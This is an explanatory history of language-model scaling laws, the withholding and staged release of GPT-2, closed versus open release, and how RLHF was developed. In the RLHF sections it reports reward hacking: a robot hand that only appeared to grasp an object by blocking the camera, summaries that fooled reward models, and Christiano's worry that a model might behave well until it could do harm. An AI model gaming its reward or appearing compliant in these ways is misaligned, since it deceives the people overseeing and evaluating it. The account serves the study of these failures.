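L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and L is the average over many tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only convert tokens into numbers. Nc is a constant, about 88 trillion, that depends on the text and how it is divided into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. The exponent, 0.076, determines how quickly the loss falls as N grows. The formula applies when the model has plenty of training text and enough time to learn from it.

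Making a model ten times larger multiplies its loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a fall of about 16 per cent. Doubling the model reduces the loss by only 5 per cent, and halving the loss takes a model about 9,000 times larger. But a modest fall in loss can be a large gain in practice. A loss of 2.30 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

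| Parameters | Loss from the formula | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.74 | 16 |
| 1.5 billion (GPT-2's size) | 2.30 | 10 |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 7 |
| 150 billion (near GPT-3's size) | 1.62 | 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly, as long as the total number of parameters stayed the same. This was good evidence for the "big blob" view, at least for transformers trained on text.

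They found similar curves for data and computation, and used them to work out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. With ten times as much computation, they recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger but using only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that this surprisingly favors model size, even though multiplying the data by ten reduces the loss slightly more than multiplying the parameters by ten. This is because larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss with less text and fewer training steps. It is therefore more efficient to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off.

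These results made it easier to justify spending money on a large model, even when returns diminished steadily, because they removed much of the risk of paying for a model no better than the last. Previously, a researcher who wanted a model 100 times larger had to ask the company to take its performance on faith. Now the researcher could train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and estimate how well the large one would perform. The company could also compare the large model with the curve during training to see whether something had gone wrong.

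The curve predicted loss, but nobody had a formula for turning loss into useful abilities or revenue. GPT-3 was also far larger than any model used to fit the curve, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that the improvement had to level off eventually. So in deciding to build GPT-3, OpenAI was judging that the trend would continue and that better prediction would bring useful abilities. GPT-2 had given OpenAI some reason to believe the latter.

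Later work kept the central finding but corrected the advice about how to divide computation between model size and data. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models and concluded that the two should grow at about the same rate. A lab with ten times the computation should therefore train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text. Hoffmann's team said the earlier study had distorted its comparisons by using the same learning-rate schedule for short and long training runs. The team also added a constant to the formula to represent the part of language that no model could predict.

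To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat an earlier DeepMind model that was four times its size and had used about as much computation. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* links GPT-3's size to the advice in OpenAI's paper. If that is right, OpenAI could have built a better model for the same money by making it smaller and training it on more text.

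### The delay in publishing

OpenAI posted the scaling-laws paper in January 2020. Ngo thinks it did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. He is unsure whether that counts against the paper, because he generally approves of publishing scientific results. He withdrew his more serious charge, that Amodei had been unwilling to hold the paper back.

The reader who estimated the delay at about six months told others to search for the word "Foresight". The likely source is Hao's 2020 MIT Technology Review profile of OpenAI, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*. If the figure is correct, OpenAI had the main results by about mid-2019, in time to use them in planning GPT-3.

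The six-month delay in publishing the scaling results does not show that anyone was worried about safety, because companies routinely keep such results private to stay ahead, and Amodei wanted OpenAI to stay ahead. *OpenAI Under Fire*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, says that OpenAI became more secretive in general during this period, keeping some projects quiet, having employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidding them to talk to the press. A safety researcher and a commercial strategist could easily have agreed to withhold the results for different reasons.

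Ngo was puzzled by the second-hand report that Amodei opposed publication. He asked how a paper could have come out against the wishes of the team's leader, and suspected that the source had been too kind to Amodei. But other executives may have overruled Amodei, or he may have changed his mind. The paper doesn't settle the matter. It credits Kaplan and McCandlish with leading the research and Amodei with providing "guidance throughout the project". Four of its ten authors (Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown) later co-founded Anthropic.

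Keeping "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" private for longer would probably have achieved little unless OpenAI had also kept GPT-3 private. The GPT-3 paper showed that the same trend continued in much larger models, and the model's abilities were more persuasive evidence for scaling than any graph. Much of the general idea was also already public. In December 2017, Joel Hestness's team at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves for translation, speech recognition, image recognition and language modelling. OpenAI's paper covered a much wider range and gave precise advice on how to allocate a computing budget, but competitors could already have learned from Baidu's work that scale brought predictable gains.

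### Would others have scaled?

Most of what went into GPT-3 did not depend on anyone's fear of AI. Google's researchers invented the transformer to translate text, and Radford's early work was an attempt to make computers understand language. Outside OpenAI, too, researchers had been using rapidly growing amounts of computation since 2012. Several companies built large language models before GPT-3:

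| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 340 million |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| August 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

The table is strong evidence that models with billions of parameters would soon have appeared without Amodei's safety argument, though it is weaker than it looks because some of the later models were not independent of OpenAI. Nvidia's largest model used GPT-2's design, and Microsoft had become OpenAI's partner. Google's two models are the best evidence of a separate effort, although Google trained them to fill in missing words, which made them less suited to writing or conversation.

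GPT-3 is harder to explain as part of a general trend. It was ten times the size of a model that Microsoft had announced three months earlier. The cloud-computing company Lambda estimated in 2020 that training GPT-3 once would cost about $4.6 million at Lambda's prices, which Google or Facebook could easily have afforded. But they lacked a leader willing to commit so much hardware and so many good engineers to a single language model.

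Other companies' responses to GPT-3 support this. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, proposed pooling the computing power of its separate language projects to train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. Facebook's researchers asked for similar resources and got little interest, so they put together what computing power they could. Large Chinese companies added language models to their existing research without reorganising around them. Irving's arrival from OpenAI helped bring about a larger change at DeepMind. Even Christiano, who tends to think that technologies arrive when conditions are right, thinks Google's early decision not to scale aggressively affected how much companies invested in AI.

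This makes it unlikely that another company would have built something like GPT-3 by the middle of 2020. But as chips improved, a model of that size would have used a smaller share of a company's hardware each year and been less risky for its leaders to approve. Researchers at Google were already asking for the chance to build one.

Amodei's absence alone would have made less difference than the absence of everyone at OpenAI who shared his fears. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all wanted to scale up, so OpenAI would probably still have built a much larger successor to GPT-2, though perhaps in smaller steps, as some of its researchers wanted, and without a safety argument to reassure uneasy staff. If people worried about AI had never founded or funded a laboratory, the work would probably have fallen mostly to Google, which had the transformer, the chips and Dean's proposal. But Google's leaders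 had not yet seen a reason to hurry.

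## GPT-2 and the move to closed release

Until 2019, AI researchers who published a paper usually published the trained model with it, so that others could check the results and build on them. OpenAI broke with this custom in February 2019 by announcing GPT-2 but withholding the strongest version. Four years later, it would not disclose how large GPT-4 was. People worried about AI safety clearly caused the delay in GPT-2's full release. Their part in the secrecy around GPT-4 is harder to establish, because by then OpenAI had a valuable product to protect.

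### Doubts about openness, 2016–2018

Hassabis was the correspondent who warned Musk in January 2016 about giving AI away. In their exchange, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), he told Musk that open-sourcing AI would not magically make it safe and sent him a link to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex.

Sutskever summarised the essay's argument for Musk. If an AI goes very quickly from modest ability to far beyond human ability (a "hard takeoff"), and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous, with enough hardware, to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was fine not to share the science.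 He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI made the exchange public in March 2024. Musk had just sued the company, calling it a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name, as Fortune reported. OpenAI (2024) quoted the emails to show that he had never taken its mission to mean giving AGI away, and they support that claim. But in the main text of its reply, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment, which had been one reason for its early openness.

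Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, examined the trade-off in more detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He expected openness to do mostly good in the short run, by spreading useful techniques at little cost. In the long run, he feared that it would keep rival developers close together. A laboratory that is two years ahead can spend six months testing its system and still finish first, but a laboratory whose competitors can read its code and are only a month behind would lose the race by testing for that long.

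Bostrom did think it plausibly good for developers to be open about their safety methods and goals, and desirable to let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans. He also granted that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. Many people who feared AI cared about this last point. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described a safety community divided over openness, and thought people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

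OpenAI said in its charter of April 2018 that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing safety and policy work would become more important. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, no other prominent laboratory was making this argument in public. The charter is fairly good evidence of motive, because OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time. But its leaders had known since 2017 that they would need billions of dollars, so they may already have had commercial reasons for keeping some things private.

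### Nine months with GPT-2

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including a senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane calls Cameron. In late 2018, Cameron and others were trying out GPT-2 inside the company, and colleagues were telling him not to release it before the American midterm elections. Around the new year, he used it to write false news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted some of the results for his colleagues, deliberately not picking the best ones, and they became much more alarmed.

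Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI held the model back partly out of concern about misuse and partly as a symbolic gesture, to show that a laboratory could depart from the default. He expected the gesture to look like "a big joke" in 2019, but thought AI researchers would need different habits within five years and would not be ready unless someone started early.

Cameron was also watching Google. In January 2019 Google researchers wrote that one of their models might one day generate long, realistic articles. Cameron was sure that Google would release its work in the usual way, and he wanted OpenAI to be first to shape how people talked about the subject. Without its caution, OpenAI would very probably have released GPT-2 in full on 14 February 2019, and Google might have released an equivalent soon after.

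When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it warned that the model could be used to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as misleading news articles and fake social media posts. It published the smallest of the four GPT-2 models and withheld the rest, along with the training code and data. At the time, it said only that it would discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it described a staged release, in which it would publish the larger models gradually.

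| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | a paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | sample outputs from larger models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | a six-month review and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | a better detector |

(OpenAI had at first given the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

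*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey from Stanford, explains that OpenAI hoped the delay would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Four universities and institutes helped with the testing. Cornell studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, Oregon looked for biases, and Texas studied how easily software could detect GPT-2's text after the model was trained further.

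In early research at Cornell, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would, so the figure describes GPT-2 with human help. In the August post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models.

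By November, researchers at Cornell had asked readers to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. This was reasonable, since anyone could already download a model that was almost as convincing. But a developer that only checks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last can keep releasing models even as the small increases in danger add up to a large one.

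The other findings were less reassuring. Middlebury's researchers trained versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company had said in August that a system in real use would probably need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them written by machines, a detector that judged 95 per cent of each kind correctly would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. At 99.9 per cent, it would wrongly flag only 990.

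OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, though it had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing. This could mean that the precaution worked, that the danger was small, or that nobody noticed the misuse. What happened after the full release helps a little in choosing between these explanations. The full model has been free to download since November 2019, and no great wave of machine-written propaganda followed within a year. The nine-month delay therefore probably prevented little direct harm.

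### Copies, and one that stayed private

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full account of the experiment, ends with recommendations for better coordination between laboratories. Coordination mattered because GPT-2 was easy to copy. The computing power to train the largest version cost about $25,000 to $50,000, and the training text came from public web pages. By August 2019, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

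Some other AI developers followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models, decided not to release the large GPT-2, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. In May 2019 they chose not to publish the largest version, but they did publish the code for training one. They also sent the model to researchers who requested it by email, after Zellers looked up their names on Google.

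Zellers disagreed with OpenAI and told Shevlane that the biggest risk lay in withholding such models, because researchers could not prepare defences against models they could not study. His team had built a detector from Grover and considered it a good enough defence for the time being. They published the largest version of Grover in September, two months before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, nearly ended OpenAI's experiment in withholding GPT-2. He had spent about 200 hours copying the model, using free computing time from Google, and announced that he would publish the result unless someone changed his mind. He assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. The mystery around the model had also made copying it more attractive to him, which suggests that announcing a dangerous model and then withholding it can backfire.

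Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team and later co-founded Anthropic, called Leahy and explained the possible misuses in more detail. Leahy was still inclined to publish. Then he spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who told him that GPT-2 itself would do little harm. What mattered, the researcher said, was whether laboratories would feel free to take their time when they had built something truly dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break such a norm. (His copy turned out to be much worse than the original anyway.)

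Two graduate students at Brown University published a real equivalent of the full GPT-2 in August. Shevlane calls the experiment a partial success because it kept such a model out of the reach of malicious people for about four to seven months. He thinks the way AI research was organised was poorly suited to a longer delay. The papers at one large conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations, most of the techniques for copying a model were already published, and no one could order a university researcher not to publish.

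MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that many researchers thought OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was a publicity stunt, while others called it a smart precaution. One critic joked that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points. Shevlane points out that academics read any claim to a dangerous new ability as a claim to credit for inventing it. OpenAI could therefore hardly have warned people about GPT-2 without advertising it. It did benefit from the attention, but the internal arguments that Cameron describes began months before there was any publicity.

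### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it began selling access through an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive its answer. OpenAI gave three reasons at the launch: selling access would pay for research, most people could not afford to run so large a model themselves, and the company could respond if someone misused it.

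The third reason is an advantage over staged release. With GPT-2, OpenAI could choose only when to release the model, and could not control its use afterwards. Through the interface, it could watch what customers did, refuse some of them and change the rules later. Shevlane considers this the furthest from academic custom of the attempts to limit AI research that he studied, and the one that gave a laboratory the most responsibility for the effects of its work. The selective access that laboratories gave to some of their strongest models in 2026 depends on the same mechanism.

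But the interface also suited OpenAI because the company needed income. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, which could then use the underlying model in its own products, while everyone else could only send text to the model and receive text back. Microsoft's billion-dollar investment explains this arrangement much better than concern about misuse does. OpenAI withheld the model at this stage but still shared most of the science in a long paper on how it had built GPT-3.

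OpenAI also stopped sharing the science behind its models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report omitted the model's size, design, hardware, training data and training method, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much, and that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing powerful AI was unwise.

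### Safety or competition?

A fraudster would learn nothing useful from GPT-4's parameter count, because he could not afford to train such a model, but Google or Meta could have used the withheld details at once. This doesn't show whether the motive for secrecy was safety or profit, because on Bostrom's argument, keeping competitors behind is itself a safety measure. A laboratory that accepts his reasoning will keep the same secrets from the same rivals as one that only wants to make money.

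A laboratory that keeps its methods secret to avoid a race should use its lead differently from one that does so for commercial advantage. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before announcing it, which is evidence for the safety motive. But Microsoft had already put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before the announcement, and was using it to challenge Google. If OpenAI was hiding its methods to avoid a race, it had good reason to ask Microsoft to wait.

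They should also differ in what they tell people who cannot compete with them. A company worried about misuse can show its methods to independent auditors without making them public. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they criticised it. OpenAI did let outsiders test GPT-4 before release, including Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and said it would share further technical details with third parties. But it chose the testers itself, and nobody set up a neutral board.

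Competition would almost certainly have led OpenAI to closed release even without a safety argument. The best evidence is that competition was enough to make Google more secretive. In April 2022 Google described PaLM, its largest language model, in detail, although it did not release the weights. OpenAI, which had been reading Google's papers, then embarrassed it with ChatGPT. In February 2023, according to the Washington Post, Jeff Dean told his researchers that Google would now publish papers only after turning the work into products. When Google released PaLM 2 that May, it did not reveal the model's size.

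That leaves a smaller, though perhaps important, role for people worried about safety. Researchers like to publish because publications make their reputations, and Bostrom observed in 2016 that laboratories had to allow it if they wanted to hire the best. Secrecy therefore makes it harder for a laboratory to hire and keep researchers. They will accept it more readily if they believe it protects the world than if they are told it protects the company's commercial interests. OpenAI had been telling its staff since 2018 that secrecy could be needed for safety, and this probably made the change of 2023 easier, though no published evidence shows by how much.

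Critics of closed release have a strong scientific case, because outside researchers cannot be sure of repeating an experiment on a model that a company may alter or withdraw. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was shutting off Codex, its programming model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, counted about a hundred papers that relied on it. OpenAI then agreed to keep Codex available to researchers, but their access still depended on the company.

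Closed release has also hurt safety research. People who study the inner workings of neural networks need the weights, and for years one of the models they studied most was the smallest GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI released in February 2019. Open models also help people whom a commercial laboratory might neglect. The Stanford survey gives the example of Google's multilingual BERT, which others could adapt to languages with too little text to train their own model.

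The usual reply to concerns about the concentration of power is that a published model cannot be recalled, while a company's power over a private one can be regulated. This is true and a good reason to keep the most dangerous models private, but a weaker defence of what the laboratories did between 2020 and 2023, when hardly any such regulation existed. Shevlane saw possible advantages in companies as places where rules could be established, and his account shows how little control anyone had over academic publishing. But in those years the companies mostly made the rules themselves.

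### How long closed models stayed ahead

Despite his earlier second thoughts about GPT-2, Leahy co-founded EleutherAI in July 2020, a group of volunteers who set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. They did so partly to give safety researchers outside the large laboratories a model to study. They published a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one with 20 billion in 2022. Worry about AI safety therefore also motivated some of the most determined opposition to closed release.

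Companies with different motives soon published much stronger models. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. In 2022, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion had planned a staged release, but those weights leaked too, after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). From Llama 2 onwards, Meta published the weights deliberately. Zuckerberg explained in 2024 that Meta's business, unlike that of its closed competitors, did not depend on selling access to models.

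The delays between some well-known closed models and roughly comparable open ones have varied a great deal:

| Closed model | Comparable open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (February 2019) | Brown students' copy (August 2019) | 6 months |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | BLOOM (July 2022) | 26 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |

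These pairs are only approximate matches. BLOOM, built by a large international group of researchers, was as big as GPT-3 but generally worse, so the true delay was longer for some uses. The research group Epoch AI has measured the gap more systematically. In late 2024 it estimated that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, and in October 2025 about three months behind on average. The two estimates used different methods, so comparing them may overstate how much the gap shrank. Test scores can also overstate the ability of open models that perform less well on unfamiliar work.

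Secrecy cannot explain most of the variation in how long open equivalents took to appear. OpenAI published its methods for GPT-3, yet the open equivalent of that model took longest. GPT-3 cost roughly 100 times as much to train as GPT-2, few organisations had the hardware, and those that did saw no reason to give such a model away. OpenAI hid both the method behind o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and the model's full chain of thought, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method it had worked out itself, along with the model's weights. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that a closed OpenAI could not stop others from catching up, and that openness attracted talented people. Sutskever had made much the same argument about talent to Musk in 2016.

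Customers can also imitate a closed model by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this in January 2025. Keeping the weights private does not prevent distillation, although a company can watch for suspicious accounts.

That same month, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 the company published two open language models, its first since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk and added little to what other open models could already do. Two days after publishing the open models, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5 and kept its weights private.

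OpenAI had thus returned to the test it used for GPT-2 in November 2019, whether a model adds much to what people can already download. Under that test, what a cautious laboratory will publish depends partly on what other developers have released. If DeepSeek and Meta had kept their models private, OpenAI would have had a weaker argument for releasing its own, and probably less desire to.

Closed release has kept the strongest models' weights out of general circulation for a few months to about two years, but it has done much less to slow the spread of the underlying methods. Because OpenAI was selling access to its models, closed release did nothing to hide the most valuable information, which was that large language models worked.

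## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

GPT-3 wrote fluently but often ignored what people asked for. In one of OpenAI's examples, it answered a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old, because it was predicting what might come next on a web page. RLHF fixed much of this. Researchers worried about AI safety did most of the work of applying it to language models, and they meant it as a first step towards supervising AI whose work people cannot check unaided.

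### How the method works

RLHF usually begins with a model that has had supervised fine-tuning. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. Choosing is quicker than writing a good answer, and people can often judge answers to tasks they could not perform themselves.

Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a number, its reward r, and the two rewards determine the chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

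P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A's reward is higher by 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1/1.37, or 73 per cent. A gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model to give the choices people made the highest possible probability. Suppose the model gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training changes the rewards more.

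In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI has mostly used PPO, an algorithm Schulman and his colleagues published in 2017. Nobody has to read the new answers, so a limited number of human choices can guide a great deal of training.

The reward model is only an approximation of what people like, however, and a language model free to chase its score will find answers that it overrates. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

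score = r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability)

β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model has become 100 times as likely to give some answer, the penalty is 0.1 × 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), or 0.46. The change is worthwhile only if the answer's reward is high enough to offset the penalty.

### Robots and video games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) first showed that this could work with modern neural networks. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI, including Amodei, and three at DeepMind, including Legg. The introduction connects the project to fears that AI systems will pursue the wrong objectives, and cites Bostrom. This is good evidence of a safety motive, since the paper came out five years before either lab had a chatbot to sell.

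"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites academic work on learning from preferences going back to 2011, and its algorithm follows the same basic approach as two of those papers. Its contribution was to make the method practical for much harder tasks by reducing the human time each comparison took. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better clip, called it a tie, or said they could not compare them. A choice took three to five seconds on average. Judging short clips instead of whole performances let the team collect about 100 times as many comparisons as the earlier researchers for less than ten times as much human time.

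On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the program receives the true score. Atari games took thousands of comparisons, with more mixed results. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert with human feedback, but it beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the racing game Enduro because people rewarded it for getting closer to the cars it had to overtake. Nobody knew how to write a formula that would reward a good backflip, but people could recognise one, and about an hour of their feedback was enough to teach it to the simulated figure.

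The work also produced an early example of the method's main weakness. OpenAI's announcement described a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object, and the people judging the clips rewarded this because it looked like success.

### From summaries to InstructGPT

Irving's team applied the method to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). With about 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Training it to summarize took about 60,000 comparisons and worked less well. The team called the resulting models "smart copiers" because they copied whole sentences from the text. Copied sentences are unlikely to be wrong, so copying was a safe way to satisfy human judges who were in a hurry.

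An accident during this project has become well known among safety researchers. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to write the text people rated lowest while staying fluent. The team had told the judges to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so by the time the researchers woke up, the model was writing only sexually explicit text.

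After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and returned to summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers collected summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, asked people to choose between pairs, trained a reward model on the choices and then trained the language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They could repeat the cycle with the improved model's summaries. In 61 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those the Reddit users had written. For a model ten times larger, with supervised fine-tuning only, the figure was 43 per cent.

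The team also measured the effect of optimising too hard for the reward. They gradually weakened the penalty and asked people to judge the summaries, which improved at first and then got worse, although the reward model kept scoring them higher. Eventually people tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly. Researchers call this over-optimisation. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's scores, but after an initial improvement the answers often get worse by human standards.

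Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton later studied over-optimisation at OpenAI by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then compared the smaller models' scores with the gold model's score, which they treated as the true value, without needing people to rate each answer. Making these smaller models larger and training them on more data reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it.

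InstructGPT brought the method to ordinary requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, which the team used for supervised fine-tuning. They also ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the team used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who wanted help with tasks such as writing, brainstorming and answering questions.

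People preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent when GPT-3 was given a few examples of the task. When a task required the model to rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased on the team's two standard tests. It also did worse on some academic tests, such as reading comprehension and French translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the last step of InstructGPT's.

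"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" says that InstructGPT was aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly OpenAI's contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

### Which model did InstructGPT beat?

In the paper's best-known result, people preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites this result against Christiano's view that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF in ChatGPT. Ngo quotes OpenAI's sentence about the result and adds in brackets that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning. If that were right, RLHF would have made up for a hundredfold difference in size, and Christiano's position would be very hard to defend.

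But Ngo misread the comparison. The small InstructGPT outperformed plain GPT-3, which had no fine-tuning on OpenAI's human data. The chart he relies on does include a 175-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning, but only as the baseline against which Ouyang and colleagues measured all the other models. Because the small InstructGPT had received both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, its advantage over GPT-3 shows their combined effect and doesn't isolate how much RLHF added.

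The same paper reports a less famous but more conclusive comparison, in which InstructGPT beat the team's baseline, apparently the supervised model, about 73 per cent of the time. In the formula above, that is a reward gap of about 1. RLHF was a clear improvement, but the baseline might still have made a usable product.

The 2020 summarization results support Ngo's view better than InstructGPT does, because in that work a model trained with RLHF beat a supervised model ten times its size. But Christiano's claim was about good examples, and the supervised model had learned from whatever Reddit users happened to write, whereas OpenAI paid people to write the examples for InstructGPT.

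Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, raised a separate doubt about the InstructGPT result, and Ngo reports it in a footnote. The model was trained to please the contractors, so their ratings probably overstate its quality. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked this. People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, though they were doing the same job as the contractors who had. Ngo first thought Barnes's point changed little, then granted that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still finds it suspicious that Christiano's retrospective links to the paper but never discusses its results, which is a fair complaint, though a weaker one once the right baseline is used.

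### Why Christiano worked on it

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. As he explains in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, rate a model's actions by their likely consequences, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because people would struggle to judge the consequences, and because a model might behave well until it could do serious harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

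He and his colleagues had ideas for dealing with the first problem, which they called scalable oversight:

- In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI. A new AI learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions.
- In Irving's debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, in the hope that a person can spot a false argument once an opponent has pointed out the flaw.
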